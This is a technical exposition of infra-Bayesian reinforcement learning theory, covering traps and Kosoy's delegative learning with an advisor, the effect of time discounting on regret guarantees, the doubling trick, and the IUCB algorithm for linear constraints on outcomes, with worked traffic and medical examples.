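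The rule does not depend on a hypothesis class, so it learns the uncountable class of all bandit hypotheses on a given set of arms.

### Traps

The bandit proof relies on the agent losing at most one round's reward from a bad pull, but when actions have lasting effects, a single mistake can lose all future reward.

Gelb's introduction illustrates this with a pair of environments adapted from a book by Marcus Hutter. In the first, an agent that starts by going left enters heaven, where it earns 1 in every round from then on. If it starts by going right, it enters hell, where it earns 0 forever. The second environment swaps the directions. Each environment is easy for an agent that knows which one it is in.

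Suppose a policy goes left on its first move with probability p. Its normalised regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, whatever the discount factor. The class therefore isn't learnable, even though it has only two members.

Putting a prior on the two environments doesn't make the class learnable. If the first environment has weight 0.4 and the second 0.6, the optimal policy is to go right. Its average regret is 0.4, the lowest possible, however patient the agent is. The theorem about prior-optimal policies is still correct, but it applies only to classes that some family of policies can learn.

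In the infra-Bayesian setting, the two hypotheses can be replaced with a single one that allows either environment, with nature choosing between them after the agent's first move. Even an agent that knows this hypothesis can't guarantee more than 0, so every policy has zero regret and the class is trivially learnable. The agent is no safer, because moving the uncertainty from the choice of hypothesis to the choice within a hypothesis only lowers the benchmark to 0.

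According to Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, researchers who prove regret bounds usually either assume that the environment has no traps or divide time into episodes. In the episodic approach, either the world resets after each episode, or the regret for an episode takes the agent's earlier mistakes as given, so an agent can fall into a trap and still have low regret. Algorithms that achieve low regret this way on sufficiently general classes end up entering every trap they encounter, which would be unacceptable for a surgical robot or a spacecraft.

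Kosoy's alternative is to give the agent an advisor. In any round the agent may *delegate*, letting the advisor choose the action while the agent watches. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least some small fixed probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long term. An advisor that meets these conditions can still be bad at the task. In a bandit problem, where no action is dangerous, someone who pulls levers at random would qualify, so an agent that always delegated could do very badly.

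The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both an ordinary MDP and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take the same action. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It also drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable, since it would otherwise keep delegating because of dangers that almost certainly don't exist.

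In the heaven and hell example, the agent needs to delegate only once. Suppose left leads to heaven and the agent is thinking of going left. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor would never go left, so the agent delegates. The advisor goes left, which rules out that hypothesis and puts the agent in heaven.

Kosoy proved that the normalised regret of this method is at most of order (1−γ)^{1/4}, while the number of delegations is typically at most of order (1−γ)^{−1/4}. If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret becomes 10 times smaller and the bound on delegations becomes 10 times larger. The proof bounds the average regret over N equally weighted hypotheses, then multiplies by N to bound the regret for each one. This is the same division by prior weight as before. The result is classical because each hypothesis fixes all the probabilities.

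### Hypotheses with states

Without an advisor, the class itself has to exclude traps. It does so if, for example, every hypothesis is *communicating*. This means that for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever nature does within the constraints.

For example, suppose a pump is either sound or worn. Each day of running wears out a sound pump with probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and each overhaul repairs a worn one with probability at least 0.5. Nature can influence how long these changes take but can't prevent them, so the hypothesis is communicating. If the lower limit on wear were 0, nature could keep the pump sound forever, and the hypothesis would no longer be communicating, even though this would do the pump's owner no harm. The condition is therefore sufficient for learning but stricter than necessary.

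When the agent can see the state, a finite class of communicating hypotheses is learnable. Each hypothesis has a guaranteed rate, which is the long-run reward per round that an agent can guarantee if it knows the hypothesis is true. This rate doesn't depend on where the agent starts, because the agent can always move to a better state first. To learn the class, the agent starts with the hypothesis that has the highest rate. It follows the best plan for that hypothesis in long blocks and tracks its reward. If its average reward falls clearly below the guaranteed rate, it discards the hypothesis and tries the one with the next-highest rate.

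A true hypothesis will almost certainly pass this test, because its guarantee applies to every block, whatever state the block starts in. The learner will therefore almost certainly never move past the first true hypothesis on its list, which has the highest guaranteed rate of any true hypothesis. It can settle on an earlier, false hypothesis only if its reward keeps up with a rate at least as high. It also loses little reward on the hypotheses it discards, since it leaves each one soon after its reward falls behind.

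The learner tests a hypothesis only by comparing the reward it earns with the reward the hypothesis implies it should earn, so it can abandon a plan for one that earns less. Suppose the first hypothesis, which is false, implies a guaranteed reward of 0.8 per round, and the second, which is true, implies 0.6. If the plan for the first hypothesis actually earns 0.7, the learner will discard that hypothesis and may end up earning 0.6. This still meets the maximin standard, because the true hypothesis guarantees only 0.6.

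Infra-Bayesian theory relies on a more general theorem, due to Kosoy, that a class of communicating hypotheses is learnable even if the agent can't see the state, as long as each hypothesis has finitely many states. Such an agent would see only the pump's daily output and would have to infer its condition. The theorem usually appears without a proof, and a complete published proof is hard to find, so it is less well supported than the bandit theorem.

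The argument for visible states doesn't carry over directly to hidden states, because a learner that switches to a new hypothesis needs to know which state it is in to tell which plan to follow. In the classical problem, where all the probabilities are fixed, the learner can wander until the probabilities of the hidden states are nearly the same wherever it began. A full proof has to deal with interference in this process from Nature, which chooses among the allowed transitions and may base its choices on where the learner started.

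Learnability also doesn't imply any particular regret rate, and hidden states make rates difficult to establish even in the classical theory. Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2025), in *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models*, obtained regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for an agent that knows in advance how each state generates observations but not how the hidden state changes.

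## What does time discounting do to the guarantees?

Learnability concerns the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so it doesn't bound the regret of an agent with a particular γ. Most of the finite-time bounds are for a finite number of undiscounted rounds, so they need converting before they apply to an agent that discounts.

### The effective horizon

An agent that earned 1 in every round forever would have a discounted total of

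$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying by 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the normalised total is a weighted average of the rewards. At γ = 0.99, the first round has 1 percent of the weight, the hundredth has 0.37 percent, and the thousandth has less than a millionth.

For γ close to 1, about 63 percent of the weight falls within the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and the rest comes later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a horizon for any tolerance ε as the number of rounds needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight. This is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 rounds, but covering 99 percent of the weight takes 459.

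One can also read γ as the probability that an agent survives each round. If it dies with probability 1−γ after every round, it lives for 1/(1−γ) rounds on average, and its chance of being alive t rounds from now is γ^t. Its expected undiscounted lifetime reward is therefore the same as the discounted reward of an agent that lives forever. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) uses this equivalence for regret and extends it to other distributions of lifetimes, each with its own discounting rule.

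### Policies that depend on the horizon

How much an agent should explore depends on how long it will have to use what it finds. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a famished bird, which cares so much about the next few seeds that it may settle for the lever that looks best so far and never discover a better one.

Many algorithms take the number of rounds, T, as an input. The *upper confidence bound* algorithm (UCB), a standard method for bandits, adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version in Kosoy's thesis, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an arm that has been pulled t times gets a bonus of √(ln T / t). After 50 pulls, the bonus is 0.30 if the agent has 100 rounds and 0.53 if it has a million, so an agent with more rounds keeps trying unpromising arms for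 longer.

The definition of learnability allows for this by letting the policy depend on γ, as it did for the farmer with the dry field.

Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, call an algorithm *anytime* if it doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance. An anytime farmer could dig on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on until the well reaches water. This single policy learns the whole class, because it eventually reaches water at any depth and digs less and less often. But the farmer would not finish a well that needs 300 days of digging until day 90,000. With an effective horizon of a million days, the farmer's regret on that hypothesis is about 0.04, whereas a farmer who planned for the horizon would have almost none.

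An anytime guarantee covers the agent's whole future, whereas a discounted guarantee at a single γ covers little beyond the first few effective horizons. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 plays perfectly for 1,000 rounds and then earns nothing. Its normalised regret is at most about 0.00004, although its undiscounted regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023) notes that an algorithm that minimises regret after T rounds must not choose bad arms too often at any stage, while one that minimises discounted regret may choose them any number of times, as long as it doesn't do so too early.

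It is less clear how well one policy can do at every discount factor. If the agent has a prior over the arms of a classical bandit, the optimal rule for a given γ is to compute a number for each arm, called the Gittins index, and play the arm with the highest. *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications* (2008) points out that this index depends crucially on γ. It considers "discount oblivious" strategies, which must earn at least a fixed fraction of the optimal reward for every γ at once, and notes that it isn't obvious in advance that any exist.

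### Two learners with the same limit

A *limit statement* guarantees that average regret eventually vanishes, while a *finite-time bound* limits regret after T rounds to at most a stated number. An agent that acts at random for its first billion rounds and then learns efficiently still satisfies the limit statement, so that statement is no help to someone who plans to run the agent for a million rounds.

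Kosoy and Pathak provide a less artificial comparison. For one class of bandit hypotheses, they describe a simple learner with regret of order T^(2/3) and a better one with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The learners' average regret per round is then of order T^(−1/3) and T^(−1/2), respectively, so both averages go to zero. But if we ignore constants and logarithms, the simple learner needs a million rounds to bring its average regret down to 0.01, while the better one needs 10,000. To reach 0.001, the simple learner needs a billion rounds and the better one needs a million.

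The simple learner is slow because it plays each chosen arm for a block of n rounds and averages the results. Longer blocks make the averages less noisy, but each block spent on a bad arm adds more regret. The resulting regret bound is of order n + T/√n, and a block length of about T^(2/3) balances the two terms. With a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the bound is about 20,000, compared with 1,000 for a learner whose regret is √T.

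### Converting a bound on rounds into a discounted one

For bandits, the conversion takes a few lines of algebra. It also works for tasks divided into episodes, if each episode counts as one round and the discount applies from one episode to the next.

Take a hypothesis with maximin value f*, and an environment that obeys it. Let R_T be the regret after T rounds in that environment, which is T times f* minus the agent's expected total reward, and let R_0 = 0. The shortfall in round T alone is R_T − R_{T−1}, so the discounted regret is

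$$\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{T-1}(R_T - R_{T-1}) = \sum_{T=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{T-1}R_T - \sum_{T=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{T}R_T = (1-\gamma)\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{T-1}R_T.$$

The middle step works because each R_T appears twice, once in its own round with weight γ^(T−1) and once in the next round with weight −γ^T. Normalising multiplies the result by a further 1−γ. If R_T is at most C√T for every T, then for γ close to 1 the normalised regret is at most about

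$$(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{T-1}\,C\sqrt{T} \;\approx\; \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,C\sqrt{1-\gamma} \;\approx\; 0.89\,C\sqrt{1-\gamma}.$$

Discounted regret is the total regret that a mortal agent can expect by the time it dies, if its chance of dying right after round T is (1−γ)γ^(T−1). Normalising divides this by the agent's average lifespan.

The normalised bound is therefore 0.089C at γ = 0.99 and 0.0089C at γ = 0.9999. The same calculation for a bound of C·T^(2/3) gives about 0.90·C·(1−γ)^(1/3), which shrinks much more slowly as γ approaches 1. With C = 1, the two bounds compare as follows.

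| Effective horizon | Normalised regret from √T | Normalised regret from T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.0089 | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00089 | 0.0090 |

Maximin regret needs one more step because the identity holds for each environment separately and the worst environment may depend on T. The bound C√T holds for every environment that satisfies the hypothesis, so the converted bound does too.

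The sum includes every number of rounds T, so the agent needs a single policy whose bound holds at every T.

### The doubling trick

The *doubling trick* is a standard way to turn a fixed-horizon algorithm into an anytime one. The agent runs the algorithm for 1 round, then restarts it for 2 rounds, then 4, then 8 and so on, forgetting everything at each restart. Besson and Kaufmann trace the trick to a 1995 paper by Auer and colleagues.

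Suppose the algorithm's maximin regret is at most C√n when it runs for n rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the agent has completed runs of 1, 2, 4, … up to 256 rounds and is near the end of a run of 512. Its total regret is at most C times the sum of the square roots of these lengths, which is about 75C. An algorithm designed for 1,000 rounds would have a bound of about 32C. In general, the doubling trick multiplies a √T bound by at most √2/(√2−1), or about 3.41. Besson and Kaufmann calculate that making each horizon about 2.6 times the previous one, instead of doubling it, lowers the factor to 3.33.

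The unfinished run does not weaken the bound. If an agent had high maximin regret when it stopped early, nature could have responded to every later action with its worst allowed distribution, and the agent's regret over the full run would have been at least as high. The algorithm's guarantee also applies again at each restart, even though nature remembers the earlier runs, because a true hypothesis constrains the environment after every history.

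Appel and Kosoy state their main algorithm for a known T, but note that the doubling trick makes it anytime with comparable performance. The conversion to discounted regret then applies, with a constant of about 3 instead of 0.89.

The runs have to get longer. If the agent restarted every 100 rounds, the bound would be 10C for each run, or 0.1C per round forever. Doubling the length is too slow for some bounds. In some classical bandit problems regret grows only like log T, and Besson and Kaufmann prove that doubling raises this to order (log T)². The regret from each run is proportional to the logarithm of its length, so it rises like 1, 2, 3 and so on over about log T runs. Horizons that grow by squaring, such as 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, preserve a logarithmic bound.

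### When the benchmark depends on the discount factor

The conversion assumes a benchmark of f* per round for every T and γ. But when actions change the state of the world, the best guarantee can depend on how far ahead the agent looks.

*Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Liu and Su, 2020) gives an example with two regions joined by a chain of low-reward states. In a version with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent earns 0.5 a round in its home region, nothing during a crossing of 100 rounds, and 1 a round in the far region. Nature has no choices here, so the maximin value is the highest expected return the agent can get. After normalising, staying at home is worth 0.5 and crossing at once is worth γ^100. Crossing is therefore worth 0.37 at γ = 0.99, where the agent should stay, and 0.99 at γ = 0.9999, where it should cross.

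Regret bounds for a single long life usually compare the agent with the best long-run average reward per round, which is 1 in this example. An agent with γ = 0.99 that stays at home acts optimally, but its regret against that benchmark is 0.5T after T rounds. The conversion formula would give a normalised regret of 0.5, when the true figure is 0.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose an agent can earn 1 a round by picking ripe fruit for the first 100 rounds, and afterwards no policy can earn more than 0.5 a round. The best long-run rate is 0.5, so an agent that ignores the fruit and earns 0.5 throughout has no regret by that standard. But at γ = 0.99, its normalised reward is 0.32 lower than that of an agent that picks the fruit.

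Liu and Su propose a different measure, which compares the reward at each step with 1−γ times the best discounted total available from the agent's current state. For ordinary MDPs with S states and A actions, they report that follow-up work by He and colleagues settled the best possible bound, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAT}{1-\gamma}}.$$

This is smaller than T only when T exceeds SA/(1−γ). With 20 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.99, T must exceed 4,000 steps, or 40 effective horizons. By then, a total discounted from the first round gives almost no weight to further rewards. The measure therefore suits an agent that keeps operating and restarts the same discount at every step. But as in the episodic approach, an agent can fall into a trap and still have low regret.

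### Hypotheses that mention the discount factor

Learnability requires the regret on each fixed hypothesis to vanish as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The agent's policy may depend on γ, but its hypotheses may not. If a hypothesis depended on γ, it would change as γ approached 1, and the time needed to test it could grow as fast as the agent's effective lifespan.

An agent might consider the hypothesis that a hot stove will burn it at most 1/(2(1−γ)) times, which is half the effective horizon, and then start turning things to gold. It can test this only by touching the stove that many times. If the hypothesis is false, the agent is burned for half its effective horizon and gains nothing, but if it is true, an agent that never tries misses the gold.

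Suppose a round away from the stove earns 0.5, a burn earns 0, and the gold is worth 1 in every later round. For γ close to 1, an agent that tests the claim immediately has a normalised regret of about 0.20 if the claim is false, and an agent that never tests it has a regret of about 0.11 if the claim is true. Delaying the test or deciding at random can lower one of these figures while raising the other, but the larger is always at least about 0.07. A longer effective horizon doesn't help because the required number of burns grows with it. If the claim instead specified 10,000 burns, the regret from testing it would become negligible once the horizon was long enough.

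The ban rules out some useful hypotheses. An agent that happens to get much more reward than its true hypotheses guarantee can waste some of the surplus, even by touching a stove it knows is hot, and still have low maximin regret. A hypothesis that everything except the stove brings in at least a certain average reward over the agent's life would raise the benchmark and remove much of that surplus. But if the agent discounts, the weights in that average depend on γ, so the ban excludes the hypothesis.

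A hypothesis can use a fixed period instead, such as at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds. The definition allows this because the period doesn't depend on γ. But if good and bad observations come in longer and longer runs, a run of bad ones will eventually outlast any fixed period and make the hypothesis false, even if half of all observations are good in the long run.

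## How fast can an agent learn linear constraints on outcomes?

Exp3's regret bound is no use when there are infinitely many arms, so the agent then needs hypotheses with some structure. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy proves a √T regret bound for hypotheses that impose linear equations on the average outcome.

### Two roads and one total

The traffic-light example is set in a toy city with three roads. Two start in the same residential neighbourhood, one leading to the beach and the other to the cinema, and the third crosses both. An arm sets how long the lights stay red and green at the two crossings. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting.

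The chance that a driver meets a red light is the fraction of time it is red, and a driver who meets one waits half the red period on average. Suppose the light on the beach road is red for 20 seconds and green for 40, and the light on the cinema road is red for 30 and green for 30. The average wait is then 3.3 seconds for beach drivers and 7.5 for cinema drivers. Drivers on the third road pass both crossings, where their light is red while the other road's is green, so they wait 13.3 seconds at one and 7.5 at the other, or 20.8 in total.

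A hypothesis specifies two expected values, such as 2,000 trips a day on the third road and 6,000 leisure trips in total. It doesn't specify how the leisure trips split between the beach and the cinema, so nature chooses the split, and residents may look at the light settings before they decide. In the worst case, they all go to the cinema and the city's drivers wait a total of about 24 hours, compared with about 17 hours if they all went to the beach.

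To find the best arm, the agent has to learn the two totals, which determine how much green time should go to the leisure roads instead of the third road. It doesn't have to predict the split, because the best arm treats the two leisure roads alike. Shortening the wait on only one of them would slow the third road without improving the worst case.

### Four assumptions

The theorem applies to problems in which every outcome is a vector y in some bounded convex set $\mathcal{D}$. Kosoy makes four assumptions.

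First, a hypothesis constrains only the mean of the outcome. It specifies which means are possible after each action and allows every distribution with such a mean. This loses no generality if there are finitely many outcomes. The third of eight outcomes, for example, can be written as a vector with a 1 in third place and 0 elsewhere, and the mean of such vectors is the list of probabilities. If the agent observes a single number, adding its square and cube as coordinates lets a constraint on the mean also constrain the spread.

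The second assumption is that the possible means form a flat slice of $\mathcal{D}$. This means the constraints are linear equations, such as "beach plus cinema equals 6,000", not inequalities, such as "at most 6,000".

The third is that the reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change faster than the outcome does, measured in a norm fitted to $\mathcal{D}$. With finitely many outcomes, this holds whenever the rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the reward isn't convex, one can replace it with the lowest expected reward compatible with each mean. This leaves every worst-case value unchanged, so a regret bound for the replacement also holds for the original. But the replacement may be steeper, which weakens the bound.

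The fourth assumption ties the hypotheses together. Each one corresponds to a vector z in a space with finitely many dimensions, and a known map F turns z into equations. After action a, the possible means are the points y in $\mathcal{D}$ for which

$$F(a, z, y) = 0.$$

F must be *bilinear* in z and y, meaning that it is linear in each when the other is fixed. It only has to be continuous in the action. The equations must also be independent of each other and leave at least one possible mean for every action.

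For the city, we can take z = (1, z₁, z₂) and y = (1, beach, cinema, third), where the 1s allow a linear equation to include a constant. The map is then

$$F(a,z,y) = (\text{third} - z_1,\;\; \text{beach} + \text{cinema} - z_2).$$

The dimension of the space containing z is $D_Z$, which is 3 here, and the number of equations is $D_W$, which is 2.

Because the equations are bilinear, the agent can use them both to work out which average outcomes to expect for a fixed z and to infer which vectors z could have produced an average outcome it has observed.

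The ordinary *linear bandit* is a special case in which each arm is a vector, the outcome is the reward, and the single equation sets the mean reward equal to the product of z and the arm. This determines the mean, so nature can choose only the shape of the noise around it.

If the agent sees only its reward, however, a hypothesis that meets the second assumption must either fix the expected reward exactly or leave it unconstrained. This is because the possible means lie on a line segment, and a flat slice of a segment is either a single point or the whole segment. Kosoy's agents therefore observe a richer outcome, such as the traffic on each road.

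### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, *IUCB* ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), starts with every vector z in the class as a candidate and repeats the following cycle.

1. Find the candidate with the highest maximin value.
2. Play the best arm for that candidate again and again, keeping track of the average outcome ȳ.
3. After each play, find the vectors z for which ȳ would satisfy the equations exactly. Stop when some candidate is at a distance of at least 2(D_Z + 1)η/√n from all of them, where n is the number of plays in this cycle.
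4. Discard every candidate whose distance is more than η/√n, and begin a new cycle.

The quantity η/√n allows for random variation. Because η depends slightly on T, the algorithm must be given T in advance or use the doubling trick. The stopping rule makes the agent wait until it can make a deep cut in the set of candidates. With $D_Z$ = 10, each cut reduces the set's width in the relevant direction to at most 1/22 of its previous value.

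In the city, the agent at first prefers the hypothesis that nobody drives, since that would mean no waiting. It plays an arm, and the average traffic soon rules out nearly every hypothesis. The agent keeps a small range of totals around 2,000 and 6,000 and plans for the lightest traffic in that range.

A cycle can also go on forever, if the average outcome remains compatible with all the candidates. This does no harm. Let v* be the true maximin value, and let K be the set of means that the chosen candidate allows for its arm a. As long as the true hypothesis is still a candidate, the regret after n plays satisfies

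$$n v^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n} r(a, y_t) \;\le\; n \cdot \mathrm{dist}(\bar y, K).$$

The proof has three steps. First, because the reward is convex, the agent's average reward is at least the reward at ȳ. Second, because the reward can't change faster than the outcome, the reward at ȳ is at least the worst reward in K minus the distance from ȳ to K. Third, the worst reward in K is at least v*, because the agent chose the candidate with the highest maximin value. So if the outcomes fit a false hypothesis with a high maximin value, the agent still earns roughly that value or more. Nature can keep the reward lower only by producing outcomes that don't fit the hypothesis, which the agent can use to shrink its set of candidates.

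Steps 1 and 3 are optimisation problems, and Kosoy doesn't show how to solve them efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak later found a polynomial-time learner for the special case where the arms and outcomes both form balls.

### From outcomes to parameters and back

The agent observes outcomes and uses them to rule out parameters, so the proof has to convert between errors in outcomes and errors in parameters. Each conversion introduces a quantity that has no counterpart in the classical theory.

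The first is R, which Appel and Kosoy describe as a generalised *condition number*. F(a, z, y) measures how badly an outcome y violates the equations. The same error in the outcome may produce a large violation under one action or hypothesis and a tiny one under another. R measures how much this sensitivity varies. An error of size e in the average outcome can make the true vector z appear up to R × e away, so the agent needs a margin η proportional to R.

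Multiplying an equation by a nonzero constant can change R but keeps the same solutions, so it is best to use the scaling that makes R smallest. If every hypothesis determines the mean outcome exactly, R is at most 2.

The second quantity is the *sine*, S, which measures how squarely the plane defined by the equations cuts $\mathcal{D}$. (The plane may also be a line or a flat space of more dimensions.) Only the part of the plane inside $\mathcal{D}$, called the slice, contains possible means. For each point on the plane outside $\mathcal{D}$, we divide its distance to $\mathcal{D}$ by its distance to the slice. The sine of the plane is the lowest value of this ratio, and S is the lowest sine over all actions and hypotheses.

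Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ is a disc of radius 1 and the plane is a line at distance h from the centre. The sine is then √(1 − h²), which is 1 for a line through the centre, 0.8 for h = 0.6, and 0.014 for h = 0.9999. In the last case, the slice is a segment of length 0.028 at the top of the disc. The point (0.1, 0.995) on the disc's edge is within 0.005 of the line but 0.086 from the slice.

That difference matters because a hypothesis guarantees its maximin value only for means in the slice. An average outcome that nearly satisfies the equations may still be far from every mean the hypothesis allows, and may bring a much lower reward. An average outcome at distance e from the plane can be up to (1/S + 1) × e from the slice.

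Many natural constraints have a large sine. When there are finitely many outcomes, an equation that sets the probability or conditional probability of one event has S = 1. If a hypothesis sets the probabilities of k events, any combination of which can occur, S is at least 1/k.

### Shrinking the set of candidates

The regret bound holds because the agent can make only a limited number of deep cuts before almost nothing is left to cut.

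The cuts almost certainly never remove the true vector z. Nature may choose a different mean in every round, but each mean satisfies the true equations, so their average does too. ȳ differs from this average only by random noise, which shrinks like 1/√n.

Each cut also removes at least a fixed share of the volume of the smallest convex set that contains the candidate set. In many dimensions, a cut could remove only a long spike with almost none of the volume, but Kosoy shows that cutting the width by a factor of D + 1 in D dimensions is enough to prevent this. The proof uses the cone from the point of the set farthest from the middle of the slab that will remain to the near face of that slab. Extending the cone to the far face makes it longer by a factor of 1 + 2/D, and so multiplies its volume by (1 + 2/D)^D, which is less than e². The part of the set that remains therefore has at most e²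 − 1 times the volume of the original cone, which the cut removes. Every cut thus removes at least 1/e² of the volume, or about 13.5 percent.

The volume can't keep shrinking at this rate unless the set becomes thin in some direction. Once its width in a direction falls below about 2/√T, the proof drops that direction and repeats the argument with one dimension fewer. IUCB cuts twice as deep as the volume argument needs, to allow for the dropped directions. Up to logarithmic factors, each of the $D_Z$ stages takes a number of cuts proportional to $D_Z$, so the total number of substantial cuts is of order $D_Z^2$.

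Until the stopping rule applies, all candidates are within 2(D_Z + 1)η/√n of the vectors that fit the average outcome, so a cycle of n rounds has regret of order $D_Z \eta \sqrt{n}/S$. If T rounds contain m cycles, the square roots of the cycle lengths sum to at most √(mT), which is of order $D_Z\sqrt{T}$ when m is of order $D_Z^2$. The remaining rounds, in which the candidate set is already thin, add a regret term that also grows like √T.

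This gives Kosoy's Theorem 2. For every hypothesis in the class, the maximin regret of IUCB is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\, \sqrt{T} \;+\; C D_Z^2,$$

up to logarithms, where C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. One factor of $D_Z$ comes from the depth of the cuts and the other from their number. R and the power of $D_W$ come from the margin η. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the agent only ever plays arms that are best for some hypothesis.

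The dependence on $D_Z$ can be improved. For ordinary $D$-dimensional linear bandits, the theorem gives a regret bound of $D^2\sqrt{T}$, whereas classical algorithms achieve $D\sqrt{T}$. Appel and Kosoy later used a different method to reduce $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$ in the robust case too.

### Why the bound needs S and R

Kosoy shows with two examples in her thesis that a better proof could not remove the two unfamiliar quantities from the bound. In each example, every other quantity in the bound stays fixed or depends only on the dimension, but no algorithm can achieve a regret bound of the usual kind.

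In the example for R, the outcome set is a disc and the reward is minus the horizontal coordinate. The agent picks a direction x within 22.5 degrees of vertical. The hidden parameter z is a direction within 22.5 degrees of horizontal. The mean outcome must lie on the line through the centre that is perpendicular to

$$z + \lambda\,(x \cdot z)\,x,$$

where λ is a very large number. If x is exactly perpendicular to z, the second term vanishes and the line is close to vertical, so the horizontal coordinate stays small and the reward can't fall below −0.38. If x is even slightly off, the second term dominates. The line is then close to horizontal, and the guaranteed reward drops to about −0.92 or lower.

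The agent has to hit the right direction with an error of no more than about 1/λ, and the other directions give it almost no hint, since the line is then nearly the same whatever z is. Every algorithm has an average regret over the possible z of at least order

$$\min\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{T}},\; T\right).$$

If λ = T^{3/2}, the agent loses at a constant rate for all T rounds, even though $D_Z$ is 2, $D_W$ is 1 and S is 1. Only R is large, at up to λ + 1.

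The example for S is also a search problem. The outcome set is a cone whose base is a ball in d dimensions. Let v be the mean position of the outcome across the cone and h its mean height above the base. The agent picks a unit vector x and earns x · v. The hidden parameter is a unit vector u, and the constraint is

$$h = \varepsilon\,(1 - 2\,u \cdot v)$$

for some tiny ε. Since h can't be negative, u · v is at most ½. The agent can therefore guarantee −½ by playing x = −u.

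Unless x is very close to −u, nature can respond with v = −(½ + δ)x, and the agent loses δ a round. The agent then learns only that −u isn't in a small region around x, so it has to search the surface of the ball region by region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with d. The agent could learn more from the height, but when ε is small, nature can satisfy the equation by producing an outcome at the tip of the cone with probability at most 3ε each round. If ε = 1/T, there is a fair chance that no such outcome occurs in T rounds.

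The resulting regret is at least of order T^{(d−3)/(d−1)}, which is T^{0.5} for d = 5, T^{0.8} for d = 11 and T^{0.98} for d = 101. So no exponent below 1 works for every dimension unless the bound also includes S. In this example S is small because the plane lies almost flat against the base of the cone.

If a regret bound has the form √T times a function of R, the examples imply that the function must grow at least as fast as R^{1/3}. For 1/S, the corresponding power is roughly ½. The bound in Theorem 2 is proportional to R and 1/S, so the true dependence on each could be anywhere between these powers and linear.

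### Equations and inequalities

The cone example also shows why Kosoy requires equations. As ε goes to zero, its constraint becomes the inequality u · v ≤ ½. Adding a slack variable that takes up the difference turns any inequality into an equation, and the height of the cone is such a variable. But if the agent rarely observes the slack, the equation is no easier to learn than the inequality.

With an equation, every average outcome that nature can produce limits z to the vectors that fit it. With an inequality, nature can choose outcomes well inside the limit, which leave most candidates possible. In the cone, each response rules out one small region of possible vectors u, whereas a visible equation would rule out everything except a thin slab. Kosoy reports meeting the same obstacle in her early attempts at a regret bound, where each hypothesis was an inequality on the expected reward.

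Inequalities are still learnable in many cases. The two-armed bandit whose arm A gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 falls outside Theorem 2, because its constraint is an inequality and the agent sees only the reward. But Exp3 handles it easily because there are only two arms. Inequalities are a problem when there are too many arms to try one by one and the agent has to infer the value of one arm from its experience with others.

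### A medical example

Kosoy's second example works out the bound numerically for a doctor who sets the doses of several medicines each month. The patient may have any of three symptoms, A, B and C. From earlier studies, the doctor knows that the probability of A is f(a) + z·g(a), where f and g are known functions of the doses and z is an unknown constant for this patient. The probability of C has the same form, with a different constant for each of the four combinations of A and B. Symptom B is poorly understood and may depend on the patient's whole history, so the hypotheses let nature choose whether it occurs.

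These conditions fit the theory because a conditional probability gives a linear equation. If C occurs with probability p when A and B are both present, then

$$P(A,B,C) - p\,\big[P(A,B,C) + P(A,B,\text{not } C)\big] = 0.$$

If B never occurs, every term is zero and the equation holds for any p. Nature can therefore keep the doctor from learning p for years by preventing B. The doctor loses nothing in the meantime, because p affects only patients who have B. Once B appears, the doctor can start to learn p.

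There are five unknown constants. Each takes up two dimensions, because f(a) + z·g(a) has a constant term, so $D_Z$ = 10. Each constant also gives one equation, so $D_W$ = 5. The sine is 1, since the equations fix conditional probabilities one symptom at a time. R is at most 12, which is 2 for each constant by itself, multiplied by twice the number of symptoms. The coefficient of √T is then

$$12 \times 1 \times 10^2 \times 5^{5/6} \approx 4{,}600.$$

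If the rewards span a range of 1, regret can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only when 4,600√T is less than T, which takes about 21 million rounds. (Kosoy allows a range of up to 2, which would lower the figure to about 5 million.) With one prescription a month, 21 million rounds would take 1.75 million years, and the constants are for a single patient.

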